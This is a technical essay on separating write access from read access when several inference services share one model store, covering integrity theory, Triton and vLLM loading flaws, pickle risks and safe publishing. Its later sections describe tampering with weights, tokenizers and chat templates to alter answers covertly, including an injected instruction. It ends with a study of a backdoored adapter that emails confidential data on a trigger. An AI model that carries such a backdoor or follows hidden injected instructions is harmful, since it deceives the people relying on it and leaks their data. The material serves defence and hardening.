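# Separating the right to change AI models from the right to serve them when services share model storage

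## Model files, the services that use them, and the rights each holds

A serving process is a running program that loads a machine-learning model's files from storage and uses the model to answer users' requests. Organisations that run several of these programs often keep one copy of the files in a shared directory, network volume or storage bucket. Every program has to read the files, but very few have any reason to change them. Programs often get both rights anyway, because the usual way of attaching shared storage grants read and write access. A program with write access can then change the files that the others load.

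This is an access control problem, and the most relevant ideas date from the 1970s. Models complicate it because their files are so large that sharing them is hard to avoid, and because several kinds of file together determine how a model behaves.

### What a model consists of

The weights, the numbers that training produces, take up nearly all of a model's storage space. A language model also needs a configuration file, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model works on, and usually a chat template that arranges a conversation into a single text. It may also have an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour. A few models come with Python code which, according to Intel's *Security* guide for its inference containers, runs while the model loads. A model artefact is any file that a server loads to run a model.

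NVIDIA's *Model Repository* describes the fixed layout that Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, uses for these files. Each model has its own directory, which contains a configuration file, optional label files, and version directories that hold the model itself. According to NVIDIA's *Model Configuration*, the configuration must at least specify the platform or backend, the software component that executes the model. Someone who edits this text file can change how the server runs the model without changing its weights.

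The model store is the directory, volume, bucket, registry or cache from which servers load artefacts. In Triton, it is called the model repository.

### Why services share one copy

At two bytes per parameter, models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters take up about 2, 14 and 140 GB. Kliukovkin (2026) ran tests with these sizes in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*. If each copy of a server downloads its own model files, it must do so every time it starts, and it can't answer requests until the download finishes. In those tests, this took around forty minutes for the largest size. Each copy also needs its own disk space, so three servers that download the same 70-billion-parameter model use 420 GB for three identical sets of files. Kliukovkin also gives an organisational reason for keeping models separate from the serving software, which is that different teams produce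 them on different schedules.

The usual remedy is to download the model once and share it. Many organisations run their servers on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a cluster of machines in units called pods. NVIDIA's *Model Caching* describes three steps for Dynamo, the company's software for serving language models on such clusters: creating a shared volume, running a one-time job that downloads the model into it, and mounting the volume in every worker. All current Dynamo recipes follow this pattern. The volume must have the access mode ReadWriteMany so that several pods can mount it at once. In the sample configuration, the workers' mount has only a volume name and a path, with no read-only option. NVIDIA also suggests mounting the volume in the frontend, which receives requests, if it is to reuse the tokenizer and configuration files. A frontend that runs no model would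 then have the same mount as the workers.

NVIDIA's *Caching NIM Models*, a guide for the company's packaged model services, explains that many pods can use one cached model on network storage. For a model too large for one machine, NVIDIA's *Multi-Node NIM Deployment* recommends shared storage so that a leader downloads the files once for all the workers.

Mounts are often writable unless someone asks for read-only access. AWS's *readOnly*, a reference entry for batch jobs on Amazon's Kubernetes service, lists the option's default as false. Even NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, a guide to hardening Triton, includes an example launch command that mounts the model repository without a read-only flag. A writable mount may do little harm when one team runs one service, but it becomes a problem when a second service, which the first has no reason to trust, mounts the same volume.

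### Integrity, confidentiality and two kinds of access

In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder define a permission as a particular form of access, such as permission to read, as opposed to permission to write. In the section *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, they sort security violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and unauthorised denial of use. They point out that a person can modify data without ever seeing it.

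Confidentiality concerns release, and integrity concerns modification. For models, Kliukovkin distinguishes them by asking who can read the artefact and whether it is the one the operator signed off on. A model file can need integrity protection without needing confidentiality. Anyone may download an openly published model, so its weights are not secret, but a company that runs the model for its lawyers still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy.

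*Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote at MITRE for the US Air Force, describes a similar case. A database of interstate transport routes is useful to many unimportant programs and vital to a few emergency ones. Everybody should be able to read it and almost nobody should be able to change it, but a single secrecy label cannot express both requirements. Biba also distinguished integrity from quality. A system has integrity if it adheres to the standard somebody set for it, whether or not that standard is good. Likewise, an artefact has integrity if it is unaltered from the version its publisher approved, even if it is a model with a harmful bias that the publisher overlooked.

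Inference access lets its holder send inputs to a model and receive outputs. Intel's container has no authentication, so Intel tells operators to put a gateway in front of it. Without one, anyone who can reach the container's network port can send requests, read the model's name and collect usage metrics, though none of these actions changes a file. To protect the model files, Intel recommends mounting them read-only once the download is complete, so that a serving container cannot rewrite weights that other pods will load.

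Write access is any power to change what a server will load. This includes replacing a model file, editing the pointer that selects the current version, and calling a management interface (the set of network calls that load, replace or remove models).

### Four services and one directory

Suppose a company keeps its models in a directory called `/models` on a network volume. A publishing job copies approved models into it. A public chat server loads a base model from it and answers anyone on the internet. An internal contract-review server, which only staff can reach, loads the same base model with an adapter that the company trained on its own agreements. A notebook server lets data scientists write and run Python against any of the models. Someone set up the volume from a quick-start guide, and all four services mount `/models` read-write.

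The company gives each service a trust level from 0 to 3, based on how hard it would be for an attacker to take control of it. The notebook server gets 0 because anyone with an account or a stolen password can run their own code there. The chat server gets 1 because a visitor would first have to find a flaw in it. The contract-review server gets 2 because fewer people can attempt such an attack on it. The publishing job gets 3 because it runs only reviewed changes.

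| Service | Trust level | Can read `/models` | Can write to `/models` | Needs to write | Can trigger loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing job | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by restarting the chat and contract-review servers |
| Contract-review server | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Only its own, at each start |
| Public chat server | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Only its own, at each start |
| Notebook server | 0 | Yes | Yes | No | Only its own, whenever a user runs a load command |

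The table does not list visitors to the chat page, who have only inference access. A visitor who gained control of the chat server would also gain the rights listed in that server's row.

The last column depends on how the servers handle changes to their files. Triton, for example, has three modes. In "none", the default, it loads models at start-up and accepts no changes afterwards. In "poll", it checks the repository for changes by itself, and in "explicit", it loads and unloads models when it receives a network call. The table assumes behaviour like "none". If the contract-review server ran in polling mode, every service with write access could also trigger loading by changing a file. NVIDIA advises leaving dynamic updates off unless a deployment needs them, and otherwise restricting both the directories and the loading calls to trusted parties.

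### The least-trusted-writer rule

To find out how far anyone can rely on the contract-review server's model, one has to look at the other rows of the table as well as its own. For a service *s*, let *A(s)* be the set of all artefacts that it loads. For an artefact *a*, let *W(a)* be the set of all identities that can change it, where an identity is a person, job or service to which a system grants rights. Let *t(i)* be the trust level of identity *i*. The integrity *I(s)* of what the service serves then has an upper bound:

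*I(s)* ≤ min { *t(i)* : *i* ∈ *W(a)*, *a* ∈ *A(s)* }

In words, the integrity of what *s* serves is no higher than the least trusted identity that can change any artefact it loads.

The contract-review server loads the base weights, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a chat template and the contract adapter. All four services can change all of these files. The bound is therefore the minimum of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which is 0, so the lawyers have no more reason to rely on their model than on a scratch notebook.

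The order of repairs also matters. Removing write access from the chat server first, as an engineer worried about internet exposure might, would leave the bound at 0 because the notebook server can still write. Removing it from the notebook server alone raises the bound to 1, and removing it from both raises it to 2. The contract-review server's own write access then keeps the bound at 2, because somebody who controlled that process for an hour could leave an altered file for its next start. The bound reaches 3 only when the publishing job is the sole writer.

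It has to be the sole writer for every artefact. If the company restricted write access to the base model but still let the notebook server write to the adapter directory, the bound for the contract-review server would return to 0. The chat server's bound would stay at 3 because it loads no adapter.

The rule sets an upper limit but guarantees nothing, since the publisher can approve a bad file. It also covers only the model's files, so anyone who can change the server software, or the settings that tell the server which model to load, can defeat it. Kliukovkin explicitly assumes the same about a proposed integrity check, stating that an attacker who can rewrite the service's specification can defeat any protection applied to the artefact.

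The rule still works if a company declines to rank a public chat server against a notebook server because their risks differ in kind. In the MITRE report, each level combines an ordered class with a set of functional compartments, so two levels may be incomparable. Their minimum is then the highest level that lies below both. When two writers are unranked, the bound is therefore lower than the level of either.

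Working out *W(a)* is harder than reading a list of permissions. To learn whether someone named O'Hara could access a file, *Basic Principles of Information Protection* asks in turn whether O'Hara has access now, can change the file's access rules, can change who may change those rules, and so on. Biba found a similar problem in Multics, an early time-sharing system, where anyone who could modify a directory could gain access to everything below it. The MITRE report suggests a utility that lists every user who might gain access to a given object. For `/models`, the list would include the administrators of the volume and anyone who can edit the four services' mount settings.

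### Least privilege and Biba's model

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the example, three of the four services have more privileges than they need. One benefit they claim for the principle is that fewer programs need auditing when a question arises about the misuse of a privilege. If the contract adapter changes overnight, the company has to investigate four services instead of the one it would have to investigate under least privilege.

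The principle of least common mechanism, also from *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, is to minimise the mechanisms that several users share and all depend on, because each one could carry information between them. Models are so large that following this principle strictly, with a separate copy for each server, would take a lot of storage. A shared directory with a single writer is a compromise that keeps the common copy but prevents servers from passing information to one another through the directory.

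Biba turned the concern with modification into formal rules. He gives each program and each object it uses an integrity level, which represents how trusted it is. Under his strict integrity policy, a program may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as its own, and may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than its own. He proves in the MITRE report that under these two rules information cannot pass from an object to one of a higher level, however many programs it travels through.

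The read-write mount breaks one of the two rules whichever level the company assigns to `/models`. If the directory is at level 3, the notebook server, at level 0, may not write to it. If it is at level 0, every service may write to it, but the contract-review server, at level 2, may not read it. If the files stay at level 3 and only the publishing job can write to them, all four services comply with both rules.

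Another scheme in the MITRE report forbids nothing but records a "current corruption level" for each object, the lowest integrity level of any information that could have gone into modifying it. The least-trusted-writer rule is closely based on this scheme. Biba's level depends on the reads and writes that programs actually perform, while the rule counts everyone who is able to write, so an operator can work out the result before any reads or writes occur.

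Applied literally, the strict policy would forbid the chat server to read its visitors' prompts, because nobody has vetted the visitors. Biba's ring policy suits prompts better. It keeps the ban on writing upwards, but it lets a program read anything and makes the program responsible for checking what it reads. The ban on reading downwards is still useful for model files, and it applies to the publishing job too. A model just downloaded from a public website does not qualify for level 3. Biba left the assignment of levels to people outside the system, so someone at the company must examine the download and vouch for it before the job may copy it into `/models`.

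## How a change made by one service reaches another

An attacker who takes over the company's public chat server has no direct route to the contract-review server, but both servers mount `/models`. From the chat server, the attacker can replace the base model's weights, and the contract-review server will load the replacement the next time it starts. If the company runs several replicas of that server (identical copies that share the incoming requests), each one loads the altered file when it next starts.

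The same sequence can happen without an attacker, for example when a faulty script on the notebook server overwrites the wrong directory and changes what the lawyers' model does.

### Taking control of the first server

Inference servers accept input from unvetted users and run large amounts of code that changes quickly. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how flaws in such code could let someone with only inference access take control of the whole server. Wiz examined Triton's Python backend, which runs models written in Python. Several other backends depend on it, so a server may use it even when its models name a different backend.

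The researchers found three flaws in how the server handles memory (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334). One leaks internal information, and the others let a request read or write outside the memory meant for it. An attacker who combined them could potentially have taken complete control of a server by sending it requests over the network, without an account or password. Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on 15 May 2025, and NVIDIA released the fix in Triton version 25.07 on 4 August.

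Wiz calls the chain as a whole critical, but each of the three flaws is rated less severe on its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the out-of-bounds write at 8.1 out of 10, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025) scores the information leak at 7.5. NKI's *CVE-2025-23334*, from the institute's Hungarian counterpart, scores the out-of-bounds read at 5.9. The "critical" band starts at 9.0, so an operator who urgently patched only critical entries would have left all three flaws open.

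Wiz's report describes no test in which a second server loaded a file that the first had altered in shared storage. It lists manipulated responses and attacks on other systems in the same network as possible consequences.

At least one attacker has completed the first step in practice. On 8 November 2026, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models, at NEAR AI, a company that sells access to hosted models. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), the flaw let the intruder run code on one inference server and, from there, reach the company's infrastructure. The intruder downloaded the account details of about 100 users and gained access to 18 AI agents on an older system. The company lists only data as affected and does not mention altered model files, so the case is evidence only for the first step of the path.

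The compromised server ran in a confidential computing environment, which uses hardware to shield data from the machine's operator. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged this does not protect against a flaw in the software inside the environment. The intruder could have watched requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them.

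Version 25.07 did not fix every flaw in Triton. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists two more in the Python backend, which NVIDIA fixed in the next release, 25.08. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) describes an authentication bypass in all versions before 26.03 that could allow code execution. Its severity score is 9.8, although a US government assessment in the same record noted no exploitation at the time. In September 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed versions up to 26.06 as vulnerable. Even an operator who patches promptly will sometimes run a server with a flaw that somebody else knows about, which is a reason to limit what a compromised server can reach.

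### Writing to the shared store

Attackers who can run code inside a serving process have that process's rights. On a read-write mount, they can use ordinary file operations to overwrite the weights, edit the configuration or add a new version next to the old one, without needing another flaw. The lack of a public demonstration from Wiz is therefore weak evidence that changing a model is difficult. Intel assumes attackers can do this when it advises mounting model caches read-only.

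Triton can read models directly from Google Cloud Storage or Amazon S3 as well as from a mounted directory, according to NVIDIA. When it reads from a bucket, the server holds a credential for it, and an attacker who controls the server can do whatever that credential permits.

Some flaws give an attacker more than the serving process's usual rights. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a separate Triton flaw from the Pwn2Own hacking contest. An attacker can exploit it without authentication and combine it with other flaws to run code as root, the Linux administrator account. Root can normally write to any file on a local disk, regardless of who owns it, so file ownership alone would not protect `/models` from this attack.

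### What makes another server load the file

A changed file has no effect until a server loads it, which most often happens when the server starts and reads its model from the store. Operators restart servers to change a setting or install an update. Kubernetes replaces pods that crash, and it moves pods when an administrator empties a machine for maintenance. Autoscaling, the automatic addition of replicas when traffic rises, starts new servers without anyone choosing when. An attacker who has altered a file therefore rarely needs the right to restart the server that uses it, and can usually just wait for a server to load it.

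Security updates also involve a restart. Suppose the company ran Triton and responded to Wiz's disclosure by replacing its containers with version 25.07. Each new container would have loaded whatever `/models` held when it started. If an attacker had already altered the model, the update would have closed their route into the server but put the altered model into service. To prevent this, the company would have had to check or restore the stored files before restarting anything.

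Some servers can also load models while they are running. NVIDIA's *Model Management* explains how Triton's control mode decides this:

| Mode | Loads at start-up | If a file changes later | If someone sends a load call |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (default) | Every model in the repository | Ignores the change until the next start | Returns an error |
| poll | Every model in the repository | Detects the change at a later check and reloads the model | Returns an error |
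| explicit | Only the models named in the launch command, or none if it names none | Ignores the change until a load call or restart | Loads the model from the current files |

The default mode can give false reassurance. NVIDIA's hardening guide states that models in this mode "can not be modified", which is true of the copies the running server has loaded. But the mode does not protect the files themselves. Any service with a read-write mount can still change them, and the server will load the changed files the next time it starts.

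In polling mode, Triton checks the repository at an interval that the operator sets. It reacts to new models, added or removed version directories, and edits to configuration and label files. Anyone with write access can therefore choose when a change takes effect to within one interval. If the reload succeeds, the new model replaces the old one without an outage that might prompt someone to investigate. If it fails, the old model keeps running. NVIDIA recommends against polling in production because Triton may check the repository while someone is still changing it, a concern unrelated to attackers.

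Explicit mode separates writing a file from loading it. Someone who can only write files has to wait for a restart or for another person to send the load call. That person may not know that the files have changed since they last looked. The call can also include a new model configuration, so permission to send it is a kind of write access.

Some models include code that runs when a server loads them, so loading a changed model can do more than change the server's answers. An attacker could use such code to take over the second server too, and then write to any other store that server can reach.

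### Weights already in memory

Changing a file usually has no effect on a model that is already running. When the server loads a model, it copies the weights into its own memory, and often then into a graphics processor's memory, and answers requests from that copy. NVIDIA therefore lets operators add, change or remove most files in a model's directory once Triton has finished loading the model. The exception is any shared library that implements the model's backend, since changing one can destabilise the running process.

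When a server memory-maps a model file, later changes to the file can reach it while it is running. The operating system makes the file's contents appear as part of the server's memory and reads each portion from disk only when the server first needs it. Loaders use this technique to start faster and to avoid holding two copies of the weights. If someone overwrites a mapped file in place, the server may get the new bytes wherever it reads next. On Linux this can include portions it has already used, because the mapping and the file normally share the same cached data. The server then computes with a mixture of two models. If someone shortens the file instead, the server typically crashes when it reads past the new end.

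How long a server is exposed to changes in the model file depends on where it does its calculations. A server that copies the mapped weights to a graphics processor is exposed only until the copying ends, while one that runs the model on the main processor, straight from the mapped file, is exposed the whole time it is running.

The effect also depends on how the writer makes the change. If the writer creates a separate file and gives it the old file's name, a program that has already mapped the old file keeps using the old contents, which a local file system keeps until the last program has finished with them. Network volumes offer weaker guarantees. With NFS, a common protocol for sharing files between machines, one machine can remove a file that another still has open, and the second may then get errors when it tries to read more of it.

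### Replicas that serve different models

Running servers keep their old weights, so a change spreads unevenly through a group of replicas. Suppose the contract-review server has three replicas, all started on Monday, and someone alters the contract adapter on Tuesday. On Wednesday one replica crashes and Kubernetes replaces it. The replacement loads the altered adapter and answers about a third of the requests, while the other two replicas keep using the original. If the autoscaler then adds three more replicas to handle a busy afternoon, four of the six run the altered version.

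A mixture like this is hard to notice. A lawyer who receives a strange answer and repeats the question will probably reach an unaltered replica. If one replica in three has changed and each request goes to a replica at random, the chance that five test questions all miss the altered one is (2/3)^5, or about 13%. A question that reaches the altered replica will reveal the change only if it touches on something the change affects.

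Inspecting the store does not answer the question either. The file on disk is the version the next replica will load, but the replicas from Monday are running a version that may no longer exist anywhere else. To find out who received answers from the altered adapter, the company would need a record of which version each replica loaded and when.

### Half-written files, mixed shards and clean-up jobs

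Accidental changes reach other services the same way. Copying the 140 GB of a 70-billion-parameter model takes more than two minutes at 1 GB per second and more than 23 minutes at 100 MB per second. A server that starts during the copy reads an incomplete file. Many model formats record how much data a file should contain, so loading an incomplete file usually fails, which causes an outage rather than wrong answers.

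Overwriting a file in place can do worse damage. During the copy, the file may keep its full length, with new bytes up to the point the copy has reached and old bytes after it. A server may load this mixed file without an error.

Mixtures of versions are more likely with large models because their weights are split into many files, called shards. Two versions of one model often have the same number of shards, with the same names and sizes. If the publishing job replaces the shards one at a time, a server that starts halfway through loads some from each version. The loader reports no error because the shards fit together, but nobody has trained or tested that combination. Using a new tokenizer with old weights causes similar trouble, since the numbers that represent pieces of text may no longer match those the model learned.

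NVIDIA's rules for Triton prohibit any change to a model's directory while the model is loading or unloading. This is manageable for one server. With a shared store, the publishing job would have to check the state of every replica of every service before changing a file, and an autoscaler could start another replica a second later.

A loader can also mix versions of a model by reading the store more than once. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) describes a case in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The library downloaded a model in two requests and applied a safety check only to the result of the first. Researchers at Zafran Labs found that somebody who changed the model's configuration between the two requests could make the library run unchecked code. The maintainers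 fixed this in version 0.38.0, in May 2026. An honest publisher who updated the model between the requests could also have caused a mismatch, though presumably a harmless one.

Clean-up jobs can delete models that are still in use. A script that deletes models nobody has opened for 30 days may remove one that a server loaded 31 days ago and has used ever since. The server keeps working because the weights are in memory, but the next start fails, perhaps when the autoscaler is adding replicas because the existing ones are overloaded. In Triton's polling mode, the failure comes sooner. If a job deletes a version directory, Triton finishes the requests already under way and then rejects new ones for that version. The deletion may also change the version that users get by default, depending on the model's version policy, which selects the versions Triton offers.

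Opening a file in some text editors creates a temporary file beside it. According to NVIDIA, Triton may treat the temporary file as a new model file and reload the entire model, even if the edit requires only a minor update.

### Versioned directories and atomic renaming

Publishers can avoid most half-written files and mixed shards by putting each release in a new directory and never changing a published version. A server that loads version 7 then gets only files from version 7, even while the publishing job is copying version 8. Triton's numbered version directories already suit this approach.

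The new directory still has to appear all at once. An atomic operation is one that other programs see either as complete or as not having happened. On an ordinary Linux file system, renaming a file or directory is atomic, while copying one is not. A publishing job can therefore do the slow work out of sight and finish with a rename:

1. Copy the release into a staging directory on the same volume, outside the directories that servers scan.
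2. Check that every file has arrived, and force the data onto the disk so that a power failure cannot leave an empty file under a valid name.
3. Rename the staging directory to the next version number.
4. If servers find the model through a pointer such as `current`, create a new pointer under a temporary name and rename it over the old one.
5. Keep the previous version until no replica needs it.

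The staging directory has to be on the same volume because a file system can rename only its own files. Moving a file to another volume means copying it and then deleting the original, so the destination file is again half-written during the copy. The staging directory is also safer outside the model's own directory. NVIDIA states that Triton ignores version directories whose names are not numbers, but a server in polling mode could still treat extra files there as a change, just as it can with an editor's temporary file.

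A pointer brings back part of the problem if a server follows it separately for each file. The server might read the configuration when `current` points to version 7, and the weights a moment later when it points to version 8. The server should follow the pointer once and read every file from the directory it leads to. The operator can also name the version in the server's settings and use no pointer.

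On network volumes, machines may cache the old pointer for a few seconds after it changes, so replicas that start at nearly the same time can still load different versions. Buckets generally can't rename a whole directory atomically, so a publisher can instead upload the complete release under a new name before changing the setting that selects it.

This approach uses more disk space. Two versions of the 70-billion-parameter model take 280 GB. The clean-up job must still delete old versions eventually, and it now needs a list of the versions that replicas are using or would need after a restart.

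None of this stops a malicious writer, because it works only if everyone with write access follows the procedure. Someone who controls the chat server could change a file inside version 7 without creating a new version, add a version 9 that any server set to use the latest version would load, or point `current` at their own directory. The read-write mount lets them rename files just as the publishing job does. Atomic renaming even helps them, because the altered model arrives complete and loads at the first attempt.

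### How each extra writer adds to the risk

The least-trusted-writer rule ranks writers but does not count them. A simple calculation shows why the number matters as well. Suppose that each of the four services has a 2% chance per year that an attacker gains control of it, and that these chances are independent. The figure is illustrative and comes from no measurement. All four services escape with probability 0.98^4, or about 92.2%. The stored files are therefore exposed with probability

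1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 7.8%

per year, compared with 2% if only the publishing job can write. Over five years, the chances grow to about 33% and 10%.

These four services would not realistically face equal risks, because they differ greatly in who can reach them. The last column of this table uses assumed yearly risks, again for illustration: 10% for the notebook server, 4% for the chat server, 2% for the contract-review server and 1% for the publishing job.

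| Services that can write to `/models` | Yearly exposure at 2% each | Yearly exposure with unequal risks |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.8% | 16.2% |
| All except the chat server | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| All except the notebook server | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Publishing job only | 2.0% | 1.0% |

If the two servers are equally risky, it doesn't matter which loses write access first. When the risks are unequal, removing the notebook server's write access more than halves the exposure, while removing the chat server's reduces it by about a fifth. This matches the order of repairs under the least-trusted-writer rule.

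The independence assumption is doubtful because services often share software, including its flaws. The chat and contract-review servers may well run the same inference program. Choosing different programs would help less than one might expect. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one unsafe way of handling network messages through five programs for running language models: Meta's Llama Stack, vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied code from one project to another, and the vulnerable SGLang file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM". An attacker who knew of the flaw in one program could have looked for it in the others.

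If each service keeps its 2% risk, shared flaws lower the chance that the files are exposed in a given year, because the compromises tend to happen in the same years. That chance is 2% if all four services are always compromised together and 8% if no two are ever compromised in the same year, so the independent figure of 7.8% is close to the worst case. If a single flaw common to all four has a 1% chance of being exploited each year, and separate causes bring each service's total risk to 2%, the chance of exposure is about 4.9%.

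A shared flaw makes it much more likely that an attacker takes all four services in one year. The chance is about one in six million if the services are compromised independently, but at least one in a hundred with the shared flaw. If all four were taken, the company would have no unaffected service from which to check or restore its models.

Compromises also aren't independent when one leads to another, as happened when NEAR AI's intruder moved on from the inference server. If the 2% covers only attacks from outside, such movement doesn't change the 7.8%, because the first compromise already exposes the files, but it does increase the number of services the company has to rebuild.

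Exposed model files will not always be altered, since an intruder who wants customer data may never look at them. The comparison also assumes that the publishing job stays as safe as before once it is the only writer. If data scientists who used to write to `/models` directly now send their models through the job, it handles more unvetted files and may become easier to attack. Under the equal-risk assumption, the job's yearly risk would have to rise from 2% to 7.8% before the company lost the whole benefit of removing the other three writers.

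## What a changed file does when a server loads it

Once the contract-review server loads an altered file, the file can either run the attacker's code inside the serving process or change the model's answers without running any code. Some controls that stop the code from running have no effect on changed answers.

### Whose privileges the code receives

Code in a model file runs with the rights of the process that loads it, no matter who wrote the code. Suppose an attacker controls the notebook server, which can't open the company's agreements. If the attacker adds code to the base model, the contract-review server runs that code the next time it starts. The code can then read the agreements, use the server's credentials and connect to any machine the server can reach.

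Some Triton backends also execute code from the model repository, either in the server's own process or in a separate one. NVIDIA warns that this code has the same access to files, credentials and the network as the process running it, and that Triton provides no sandbox (an environment that confines what a program can do). Running the server under an ordinary account instead of root reduces what the code can reach. Intel also leaves the shell (the program that runs typed commands) out of its container, but Python code can read files and open network connections without a shell.

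If the publishing job loads a downloaded model to test or convert it, any code in the model runs under the job's account, the only one that should have write access to the store. The company should run those steps under a separate account with no write access to `/models`.

### Pickle files and restricted loading

Python programs often save data in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can name a function for the loading program to import and call. An attacker can choose a function that runs operating-system commands. Python's official *pickle* documentation warns that malicious data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling" and says never to load data that someone could have tampered with. Any pickle file on a volume with four writers could have been tampered with, even if the publisher created it.

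PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, saves models with pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the saved file is an archive that holds one pickle file and separate files of raw numbers. An attacker could add code to the pickle file without changing the numbers. The model could then answer exactly as before, so testing its answers would not reveal the added code.

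Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded files in a restricted mode (`weights_only=True`) by default. In this mode, the loader builds only the kinds of object that weights need, plus any that the user has explicitly allowed, and imports nothing else. According to PyTorch, this mode doesn't stop denial-of-service attacks, and memory corruption may still be possible. PyTorch's *torch.load*, the reference page for the loading function, still tells users never to load data from an untrusted source.

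Past flaws support that caution. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-41* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw, fixed in version 2.6.0, that let a file run commands despite the restricted mode. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026) describes another, fixed in 2.10.0, in which a crafted file could corrupt memory and potentially run code. Its severity score of 8.8 out of 10 is based on an attacker having to persuade someone to load the file, but a server that uses a shared store would load it at the next restart.

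The restricted mode also protects only the programs that use it. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warned that PyTorch Lightning, a framework built on PyTorch, did not enforce it. Operators can impose the mode on every call to PyTorch's loading function by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`. People are also likely to turn the mode off. When the loader rejects a file, the first fix its error message suggests is to retry without the restriction. The message includes a warning that this can run arbitrary code, but an engineer who needs to get a failed server running may do it anyway.

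### Safetensors

Safetensors is a file format for weights that doesn't use pickle. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a header of up to 100 MB, which describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The header is in JSON, a plain-text data format, and names no functions, so the loader has nothing to execute.

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's public model-sharing site. The project moved to the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch can use the format. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an external audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution, but did find some imprecision in the specification. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Stability AI, which arranged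 the audit, wanted the format to succeed. The format's simple design is another reason to believe the result, but a particular loader could still have a bug.

The benefit of safetensors disappears if a server still accepts pickle files. Some loaders fall back to pickle weights when they find no safetensors file, so an attacker with write access could replace the safetensors file with a pickle file. The operator should configure the server to reject every weight format except safetensors.

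### Python code that comes with a model

Some models need Python code that the serving program doesn't include. In vLLM, a common open-source server for language models, the `trust_remote_code` option controls whether the program may run code supplied with a model. The `auto_map` entry in the model's configuration file names that code. Intel notes that the code runs as the container's main process, before the health check starts to respond.

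Three flaws have let model files run code in vLLM with this option turned off. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* describes the first, in which one type of model configuration made vLLM run the code named in its `auto_map` entry. That entry could point to a separate online repository, in which case a search of `/models` for Python files would not have found the code.

The second flaw closely matches the shared-store problem. According to Mondoo's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr*, vLLM followed `auto_map` entries at start-up without checking the option. An attacker who controlled a local model directory could therefore run code on the server, even without being able to send it requests. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2010* lists versions from 0.10.1 as affected and 0.14.0 as the fixed version.

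The third flaw was that vLLM's own code for two kinds of model turned the option on regardless of the user's choice, as OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* explains. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2297* (2026) lists 0.18.0 as the first fixed version, so upgrading to 0.14.0 to fix the second flaw did not fix the third. Turning the option off is worthwhile, but operators should assume that anyone who can edit a model's configuration may be able to run code.

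Intel's container sometimes sets the option automatically. When an operator names a model for the base image to run, the container looks for the model's configuration in the cache. If the configuration declares Python code, the container enables that code and logs that it did so. Anyone who can write to the cache could presumably add such a declaration. Setting `INFERENCE_TRUST_REMOTE_CODE=false` overrides the automatic choice and every other setting.

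An attacker doesn't need to find a flaw in Triton's Python backend, because it is designed to run Python code from the model repository. The code is normally in a file called `model.py` inside a version directory. Each model's configuration selects its backend, so someone with write access could replace an ordinary model with one that selects the Python backend and contains their own code. This works if the server has that backend installed, even if all its legitimate models use safe weight formats.

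### Changing answers without running code

Safetensors controls what happens during loading, but it doesn't check whether the weights are the right ones. An attacker can retrain a model, save the new weights in safetensors and give the file its old name. As with mixed shards, the server loads the new weights without an error if their tensor names and shapes match the originals.

The smaller files can change the model's behaviour too. One line added to a chat template can insert an instruction into every conversation, such as "Describe any limit on a supplier's liability as standard." The lawyers would see their own questions and the answers, but not the inserted text. Developers usually write templates in Jinja, a templating language that supports conditions, so the line could be written to take effect only when a conversation mentions a particular supplier. A program that runs templates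 without a sandbox may also let them execute code.

The tokenizer also turns the model's output back into text. If someone swapped its entries for "buyer" and "seller" and the lawyer asked who normally delivers the goods, the model would still produce the number it learned for "seller", but the lawyer would read "buyer". A changed configuration could lower the limit on how much text the server accepts, and depending on how the server handles long inputs, the last clauses of a contract might never reach the model.

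A reviewer can compare a template or configuration file with its approved version line by line, but can't usefully compare weights this way, because even a relatively small adapter has millions of them.

### An adapter that leaks data

*The Mole in the Model* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a small experiment with an adapter that contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to certain inputs. Kaplan, a security researcher at Origin, trained the adapter for an imaginary pharmaceutical company's assistant, which could send email. When a prompt contained confidential drug data, the model was meant to email the data to an outside address and then answer as usual.

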